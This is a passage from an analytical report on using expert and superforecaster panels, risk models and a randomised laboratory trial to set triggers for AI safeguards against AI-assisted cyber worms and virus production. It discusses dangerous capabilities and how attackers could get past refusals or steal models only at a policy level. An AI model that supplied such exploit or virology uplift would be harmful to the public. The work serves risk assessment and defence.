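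The experts' reasons are more useful than their medians. They expected refusals to work better against individuals than against well-equipped groups, which could get past the protections or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time to find and fix so many flaws, and some thought the eventual release would cancel the benefit.

Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest between two weeks and three months after a model's release, because users are slow to install updates even when AI helps write them. Defenders might start to gain after 6 to 12 months, once software companies have used AI to fix flaws in new versions before selling them. If that is right, a trigger could require a developer to delay a release for a limited time, and forecasters could estimate how long the delay should be.

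A single developer could adopt either policy, whereas the biology panel's answers also assumed new laws, so these answers are more relevant to what a trigger should require. But the 41% and 15% apply to a release with no safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra with some. A company that compared those figures with a limit in its policy would overstate the risk of its actual product.

### How independent the answers were

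Every respondent first read a 16-page version of the GovAI report. It left out the authors' own probabilities and the reasoning behind them, so that respondents would not anchor on them by starting from those numbers and adjusting too little. But it still presented the threat as the authors saw it, so respondents who agreed that exploits are the main obstacle may partly have been repeating what they had just read. Experts who had not read it might have worried more about worms that spread through email or popular websites, or worms that combine many weaker exploits. Halstead and Righetti list these among the possibilities that reviewers raised, but leave them out of their model.

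The model's results for the authors, experts and superforecasters are of a similar size partly because they share inputs. Where the evidence was unclear, Halstead and Righetti moved their own capability estimates, such as the chance that a team of ten could build an elite exploit, roughly into line with the respondents'. They also did not ask respondents how much damage a worm would do, and used the same range of $1 billion to $150 billion for everybody.

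The researchers would prefer to show future respondents the full report, including its estimates, because disagreements would then be easier to explain, but this would make anchoring worse. They also mention the Delphi method, whose rounds could address both problems if respondents first answered from a short neutral briefing and saw the researchers' estimates only before the second round. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much those estimates had influenced respondents. If a panel's median could stop a release, someone other than the developer should write the briefing.

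### When the capability would arrive

In the summer of 2025, the panel also forecast when Elite Exploit Uplift would happen. The report's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, while its final chapter on the results gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that the forecasts "now appear conservative" because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026.

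The jump was in writing exploits rather than finding flaws. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times on the same flaws. It also wrote a chain of exploits that gave full control of computers running FreeBSD, an operating system, without any action by a user. That chain meets three of the four conditions for an elite exploit, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines for the chain to meet the fourth.

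It is less clear whether the panel was wrong here than in the biology case, where a model took the test. Anthropic reported the Mythos results itself, and its expert teams had large computing budgets, whereas the forecast concerns moderately skilled hackers. Nobody has run the study that the question describes. At first only about 150 vetted organisations could use Mythos, and the authors do not think their condition has been met. They say only that it is difficult to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet it if anyone could download the model without safeguards.

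A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what its model could do in the wrong hands without them. A forecast of when hackers will have the capability depends partly on whether developers will hold it back. Good safeguards would delay hackers' access, so a forecast that was right about the models would look too early, and one that was too late could look right. A better question for a trigger is when a developer's unprotected model could provide the uplift in a controlled trial.

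### SaferAI's attack steps

SaferAI's method multiplies frequency, chance of success and harm, as Anterola and colleagues did, but breaks them down further. Its staff start with the 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack that standard categories produce. They keep a small set of plausible ones that reflects past attacks and the ways AI is likely to help. SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattacks this way. For each, experts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each step and the damage from a successful attack.

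In a hypothetical example, 200 criminal groups each attempt 5 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 20%, so 4% of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If each success causes $500,000 in damage, the yearly total is $20 million. If AI raises the success rates to 60%, 50% and 30% and lets each group make 8 attempts, 9% of the 1,600 attempts succeed, and the 144 successes cause $72 million in damage. No single input has risen by more than 60%, yet the damage is 3.6 times as high. A panel asked only about the total could easily miss how small improvements multiply.

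The experts answer by the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method in which they also talk to one another. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and makes an estimate alone.
2. The group discusses the estimates, and superforecasters probe the experts' reasoning.
3. Each expert may revise the estimate.
4. SaferAI combines the second set of estimates.

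For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

To link these estimates to AI, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. They rank the puzzles by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, the expert imagines a model that can reliably solve that puzzle and everything easier, but mostly fails on anything harder. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve for each step in the attack that relates test score to probability.

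A curve like that is close to what a forecast-based trigger needs. Murray and colleagues want it to support claims such as "if a model scores above a certain level, we can be 90% certain that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion." The panel would do its work once, and each new model would then need only a test. That work can take each expert up to a month of part-time effort for a single risk model. It also has to be redone when the benchmark becomes too easy, because a test can't distinguish between models that all get full marks. Astra, for example, scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks.

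SaferAI found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though the mechanism differed between the nine risk models. It describes the uncertainty in its estimates as significant. A computer draws one value for every quantity from the range of a single, randomly chosen expert, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats the process many times. The resulting spread of possible damages reflects the uncertainty in the estimates, including disagreement between experts.

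The spread is still too narrow at the top, because the experts' ranges express doubt about the average value of each quantity but leave out the variation between one attack and the next. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the total wherever a few very large attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately. Such attacks account for most of the risk from worms. The calculation also leaves out some links between quantities, such as the presumable rise in attempts if AI made attacks succeed more often.

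There is little evidence yet that the numbers are right. In one check, SaferAI secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests he read them carefully, but the check tested only one person, and only on baseline figures, which rest on past cases. SaferAI also had language models stand in for the experts. Their answers closely matched those of only one of two human groups, so the two groups must have differed from each other.

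### Estimating the total or its parts

Halstead and Righetti cite research that found people estimated some quantities more accurately after breaking them into parts, and other research that found simple forecasting models did as well as complex ones or better, especially when data were scarce. Their own model has three factors for each class of attacker, while SaferAI's can have tens of quantities. Each added quantity can introduce another error. If experts overestimate each of five steps by 20%, the product is about 2.5 times too high. Murray and colleagues add that experts who estimate a narrow step may each picture a different attack, so the combined estimate may not match any attack that could happen.

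A direct estimate avoids these problems and can include routes that nobody has modelled, such as theft. In the worm model an attacker must be able to build the exploit, but North Korea used a stolen one in 2017 and, according to the paper, probably could not have built its own. Someone asked for the overall chance of a worm can allow for another leak, which the table leaves out.

The parts do show where people disagree. For a $10 billion worm without further AI progress, the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 5% look fairly close, but the later answers on capability and willingness imply a wider gap. Multiplying each group's medians, as in the table above, gives a yearly chance of a worm of about 38% for the experts, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for the authors. Such products are crude, and only four experts answered, but the gap comes mainly from the answers on willingness. The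 median expert gave a 35% chance that at least one of the most powerful states would be willing to release a destructive worm, against 3% from the authors. For teams of ten, the median superforecaster said 90% and the authors 4%. As in Righetti's biological model, technical knowledge cannot settle this dispute about motives.

Breaking the estimate down also exposed an apparent contradiction. The median expert gave a lone professional hacker who already had the exploit about a 0% chance of completing the rest of a worm. If so, AI that writes exploits for such hackers would add almost nothing to the risk, yet the experts' direct estimate rose 3.5-fold. The discrepancy may arise because the answers come from different rounds with different numbers of experts. Or the experts may have assumed that AI able to write elite exploits would also help with everything else and strengthen larger groups.

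The choice of safeguard depends on which explanation is right. Refusals and monitoring should remove much of the added risk if it comes from individuals. But respondents thought states and organised groups could get round refusals, so if the risk comes from them, a developer would do better to protect the model from theft and give defenders a head start. The direct estimate of 41% is consistent with both explanations.

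Halstead and Righetti conclude that companies should test whether their models can help people build elite exploits, and should consider protections if the models can. That advice would still hold if the true risk were a third of the panel's estimate, but the same difference could reverse the decision under a rule that stopped a release at 10%.

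## Forecasts tested against a randomised laboratory trial

An experiment can check some of the beliefs behind the panels' estimates of biological risk within months, though nobody can usefully score the estimates themselves. One of these beliefs is that AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested it in a randomised controlled trial, giving a randomly chosen group access to the models. The 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted the results before they were known.

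### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched top virologists on the VCT. The developers' safety classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, were off.

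Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the trial's five tasks formed the core: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial cannot copy itself and is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

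Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%). This difference could easily be due to chance. According to Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could change a result like this.

Most of the other measures were slightly better for the group with models. In that group, 69% completed the cell task, against 55% of the other group, and 18% produced the virus, against 12%. The group with models did slightly worse on DNA assembly, at 16% against 18%, but was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.4. A fivefold gain looks very unlikely on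 these figures, but they don't rule out a doubling.

Novices gain much more from AI models on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice in a laboratory may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

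### What the forecasters expected

Most forecasters thought that novices would do better than they did, and that AI would help them much more.

| Median prediction of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

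The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Chance could explain some of these misses. If the true success rate with only the internet was 12%, about nine of the 76 people should have succeeded, and five or fewer would do so about 9% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the group with models. At a true rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have succeeded, and a result of four would be almost impossible. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, four or fewer would succeed less than 0.5% of the time.

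The researchers running the experiment were further off than the median forecaster. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Hong and colleagues write that the work proved considerably harder for novices than pilot tests and expert consultation had suggested. On one task, though, far more people than they expected kept their cells alive without AI.

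These mistakes made the trial too small for its purpose. With few successes in either group, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer could reasonably cite it as evidence that its models did not help novices very much in mid-2025, but not as proof that they gave no help.

### How much the ranking means

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the virologists knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues call this order robust because it stayed the same in more than 75% of draws when they repeatedly redrew the groups at random from the people who had answered. The gap between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with models had a *p*-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 6.5% of the time if the groups did not differ. The gap between superforecasters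 and the two groups of specialists combined had a *p*-value of 0.24. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing definitive conclusions from a single, somewhat noisy result.

The groups' ranking also depends on the measure. Safeguard triggers usually concern how much AI adds, and the superforecasters' medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points, the virologists' 10 and the whole panel's 15. In relative terms, the superforecasters' medians imply that success would double, while the virologists' imply a rise of only a third, which is closer to what happened. These comparisons are rough, because the two medians behind each one may come from different forecasters. Still, the virologists' main error seems to have been overestimating what a novice can do with a search engine.

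A more basic difficulty is that every answer concerned one experiment. A forecaster who tends to give low numbers would have done well on it without any special insight, but badly at predicting when AI would match the virologists on the VCT.

Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial whose answers were known by then. The 15 highest scorers were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts; none were virologists. Before they saw the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small given how widely the panel disagreed about the risk.

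### What the result changed

After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

The result surprised most of the forecasters, but there are good reasons why their estimates of outbreak risk changed only slightly. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and novices with AI account for only part of either. It was also about 2028, when people would be using newer models. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

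### From a trial result to a trigger

The risks that the panel assigned to possible results of a 2026 repeat with newer models form a curve:

| Share of the group with AI models that completes the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without models | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore goes with roughly a doubling of the risk. If a panel agreed on such a curve before the next trial, it could connect the experiment to a forecast-based trigger:

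1. An independent panel states the risk it would assign to each possible result.
2. The developer, or a regulator, commits to a limit on that risk, for example 0.5% a year.
3. They use the curve to convert the limit into a success rate. A straight line between the first two points puts 0.5% at a success rate of 15%.
4. If at least 15% of the people with AI models succeed, the safeguard falls due.

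The panel would no longer have to predict how much the models help, which it did badly in 2025, because the trial would measure that. It would only have to judge what the result means for the risk, and a company that disliked the result could not dispute its meaning afterwards. In a post published by METR (2026), a co-author of the trial similarly advises companies to think beforehand about which results would trigger safeguards. The post uses a gain of 15 percentage points as its example of a larger effect. From a base of 5%, that would raise the success rate to 20% and the risk to about 0.6%, which exceeds a 0.5% limit but not a 1% limit. On this curve, a 1% risk corresponds to a success rate of about 38%.

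The rule would also have to allow for chance. If the true success rate were 15%, a group of 77 would typically show a rate between 7% and 23%. A cautious rule could use the top of the range that fits the data instead of the observed rate. For the four successes in 2025, that is about 13%, just under the threshold. This would give the developer a reason to pay for a bigger trial, which would narrow the range and make a false alarm less likely.

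A larger problem is that the panel's forecasts don't fit its own curve. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. The curve gives a risk of 0.7% for a success rate of 25%. When the forecasters learned that the true rate was 5%, their median risk estimate fell by 0.1 percentage points, while the curve implies a fall of about 0.4.

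One sensible explanation is that a rise from 5% to 25% within a year would suggest that models were improving fast and would be better still by 2028. Someone who had expected 27% all along would have no reason to think this. If this explanation is right, part of the 0.7% reflects expected progress after the trial. Alternatively, people may react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to a real one, as may also have happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey. Under either explanation, a panel should redraw the curve after each trial, before anybody knows the next result.

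The trial gives causal evidence only about the effect of AI models on laboratory skill, and the link from that skill to outbreaks still depends on the panel's judgement. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus, but less strongly with outbreaks.

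The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the 2025 trial and had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. The arrangement seems harmless for research, but it would be hard to defend if the result could delay a member's product.

### Trials are slower than releases

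The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. According to the METR post, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to validate the quicker benchmark tests companies can run on each model in between. A company could then release a model on the strength of its benchmark scores and tighten the safeguards if the next trial went badly. As the post acknowledges, this works only if the company can still change the safeguards. It can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

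The METR post also separates the date when a company should start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. Recent filters for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A trial can establish when safeguards must work, but its result comes too late for deciding when to start building them. A company could base that decision on a forecast of the next trial's result, provided the forecast was better than the panel's forecast of the last one.

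### The next trial

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters gave median predictions that 7% of the group with AI models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Under a 15% rule, a company relying on these medians would see no need to have safeguards ready before the end of the decade.

There is some reason to think the forecasts are too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, including on work that needs only a computer. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and a repeat with newer models could find a larger effect. It may not, because novices would still need to be able to carry out the better advice.

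The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of their answers between 6% and 7.5%. This agreement is not very reassuring, because they had all just seen the same result and may have started from it. They overestimated AI in 2025, which fits other research, cited by Hong and colleagues, showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. But panels have underestimated AI's test scores, and forecasts that start from the disappointing 2025 trial could easily underestimate AI too. A developer therefore can't correct for the panel's bias by always adjusting its figures in the same direction.

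Active Site has planned a new study of novices for 2026. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page inviting applications from research fellows, Active Site expects to have the data by the time the fellows start. No results appear to be public yet. If the group with access to models is again about 77 people, the panel's 7% forecast means about five successes. If that forecast is right, the chance of ten or more is only about 4%.

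## Forecasts tested against the pace of AI progress

Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial and underestimated it on the virology test. Outcomes are now also known for several larger sets of forecasts about AI progress, which cover test scores, the length of tasks models can complete and, in a few cases, the thresholds in OpenAI's policy.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered questions about threats to humanity in four stages of deliberation, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts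 more accurate. The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but they did not converge in most categories of risk, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

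Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute notes that such rules do well when many questions concern unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, as these did. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. A developer considering paying for a panel should therefore first check what a trend line would have predicted.

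On AI, both groups were badly wrong. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
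| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025. If we treat that as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but both groups gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four errors are probably not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which would have worsened all the scores.

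The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so the panel was not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

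### A panel that answers every month

The tournament collected its forecasts in a single year. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same people about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

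Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with everyone they had invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Giving more weight to the underrepresented groups barely changed the results. This partly answers critics' objection to the biology survey, that worried people are more likely to reply, but weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measured.

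Several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but the best-informed members may therefore not answer a question about, say, the next model's hacking ability.

The panel uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For quantities such as test scores, panellists give a median and also a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values that they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. If *q* is the forecast for percentile τ and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is:

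- τ × (*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (*q* − *x*) if it is below

If a panellist puts the 75th percentile of a test score at 20 points, an outcome of 30 brings a penalty of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and an outcome of 10 brings a penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The penalty for setting the upper figure too low is therefore three times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount. This suits a safeguard trigger, which depends more on how fast progress might be than on the middle estimate. Under these rules, panellists expect their best forecasting score when they report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues note that this may fail if large prizes go only to the top performers, because an extreme forecast then has a better chance of winning.

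### Coding scores and the length of tasks

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

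A reader pointed out in a comment under that post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. The experts' forecast of 14% is about two problems, so they were off by about three. That is still a bad miss, given that they expected this score in 2030, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in percentages.

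The panel's forecasts of task length use a measure by METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would take to complete a software task and reports the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. When a survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute notes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that this was already close to the experts' figure with more than seven months of the year left.

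The experts may have been following the long-run trend. From 2019 to 2025, the task length at 50% success doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the 80% figure would have risen from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. But the estimated pace depends on which years the trend covers, and progress had probably sped up recently.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a similar error by a forecaster who now works at METR. In January 2026 the best model had about a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, and the long-run trend implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress had been faster, the forecaster predicted 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecaster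 raised the guess for December to more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The forecaster doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the best models at the end of the year. A trigger that depends on this measure could therefore stop working just as models reach the task lengths that matter most.

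### A percentage that was not a probability

The panel's first survey described three versions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description came closest to reality. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

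An outside critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that two people could give the same answer to this question while holding very different beliefs, and others took up the objection. One person might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Only the second person believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. At least one panellist later admitted misreading the question, so nobody can tell how many panellists answered each version. The institute corrected its text, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists who will choose "rapid".

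The critic also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected much less still had to pick it as the closest match.

The institute asked the question this way because a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if somebody later decides whether it happened, and the institute gave that job to the panel. A forecast about OpenAI's High threshold would raise the same problem, because people can disagree about whether a model removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. If a future panel is to be the judge, the trigger should use the probability that a majority of its members will find the threshold crossed.

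### Forecasts for 2025

A different group did much better on some measures. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

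| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
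| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and overshot on one, SWE-bench Verified. Flawed problems may partly explain the overshoot. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct answers, which is enough to hold scores down.

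Of the five tests, Cybench had the largest forecast error and is the closest to a cyber safeguard trigger. Among the respondents whose reasons Epoch AI read, many had called the test hard without extending the existing trend. Many also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would draw scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would disclose.

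Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting very rapid progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that two of its members made the least accurate forecasts for RE-Bench because they had expected too much progress. Another member's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high.

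### Forecasts of the thresholds themselves

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings under the 2023 version of its policy, which had four levels from low to critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

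Three questions are too few to judge a crowd's accuracy, but the error on weapons resembles the one in the biology survey. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new weapons. They did not expect models to give useful help to people with basic training, which was the other way to reach the threshold.

A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its policy in April 2025. The median forecaster had given a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise. When a forecast depends on a company's own threshold, the company can make the question unanswerable by changing its policy. A rule based on such forecasts would need to fix the definition in advance and keep it even if the company later changed its policy.

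On 1 July 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved…* (2025), which covered each cyber level. The forecast was 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High on 5 February 2026, about ten weeks before the forecast date, and declared Astra Critical on 1 September, nearly eight months before the forecast date. The forecast gap between the two levels was a year, and the actual gap was about seven months.

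Only one person had answered, so these dates don't show how a crowd would have done. OpenAI applied the High label only as a precaution, so the forecaster may have misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be rather than the technology. The Critical rating rested on much stronger test results, so OpenAI's caution is a less convincing explanation for the forecaster's error there.

### What a late forecast does to a trigger

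Suppose a developer needs time to build its safeguards and starts work when the forecast date is that far away. The warning it gets is then:

warning = lead time − number of days by which the forecast is late

The Metaculus forecast for Critical was 234 days late. A developer who relied on it and allowed six months to prepare would have started work on 23 October 2026, more than seven weeks after OpenAI's declaration. A developer who allowed a year would have started on 23 April 2026, about four months before the declaration. OpenAI had 25 days between its first warning about Critical and its declaration. The late forecast could therefore have given a developer more time to prepare than OpenAI had, if the developer had allowed for a large error.

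This calculation assumes that the forecast stayed the same for more than a year. An active panel would probably have brought its date forward in February, when OpenAI declared High. Regular updates reduce the damage from a late forecast, but only if the developer checks them and can speed up its work.

Lowering the threshold is a similar remedy for triggers that use a probability. Suppose a rule in 2022 had required preparations for any AI result that a panel gave at least a 10% chance. By the probabilities in the tournament table, the experts' forecasts would have triggered it for three of the four results and the superforecasters' for one. A 5% threshold would have raised those counts to four and three. A lower threshold also brings more false alarms, but the table cannot show how many because it lists only things that happened.

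The damage from a wrong forecast also depends on how the developer uses it. If tests decide when safeguards are due, a forecast that predicts a dangerous capability too late only leaves the developer less time to prepare. If a low forecast excuses the developer from testing, a dangerous model can be released without safeguards, and nobody learns of the mistake until someone uses the model. A developer can avoid the worse result by letting outside forecasts bring tests and safeguards forward but never postpone them.

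### Whether past errors can correct the next forecast

If panels usually predict AI progress too late, a developer could adjust their figures instead of distrusting them, for example by multiplying the odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen) by a fixed factor. Raising the superforecasters' average of 9.7% in the tournament to 50% takes a factor of about 9.3. The same factor would raise the 2025 crowd's 30% for the weapons threshold to 80%, which looks much better in hindsight. The tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. There, the factor would raise the superforecasters' 1% to 8.6%, almost the same as the experts' unadjusted 9%.

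The adjustment looks good partly because it is based only on events that happened, and raising the forecast for such an event always improves its score. To tell whether a factor of 9.3 is too large, the developer would need the AI results that superforecasters thought unlikely and that did not occur.

It would also need to know that the next question is of the same kind. In a single year, the same crowd was right about FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The crowd also overestimated public concern threefold and underestimated revenue by almost half. An upward adjustment would have made the laboratory trial's forecasts worse. Safeguard triggers usually concern what people can do with a model, and forecasts of that have been both too high and too low.

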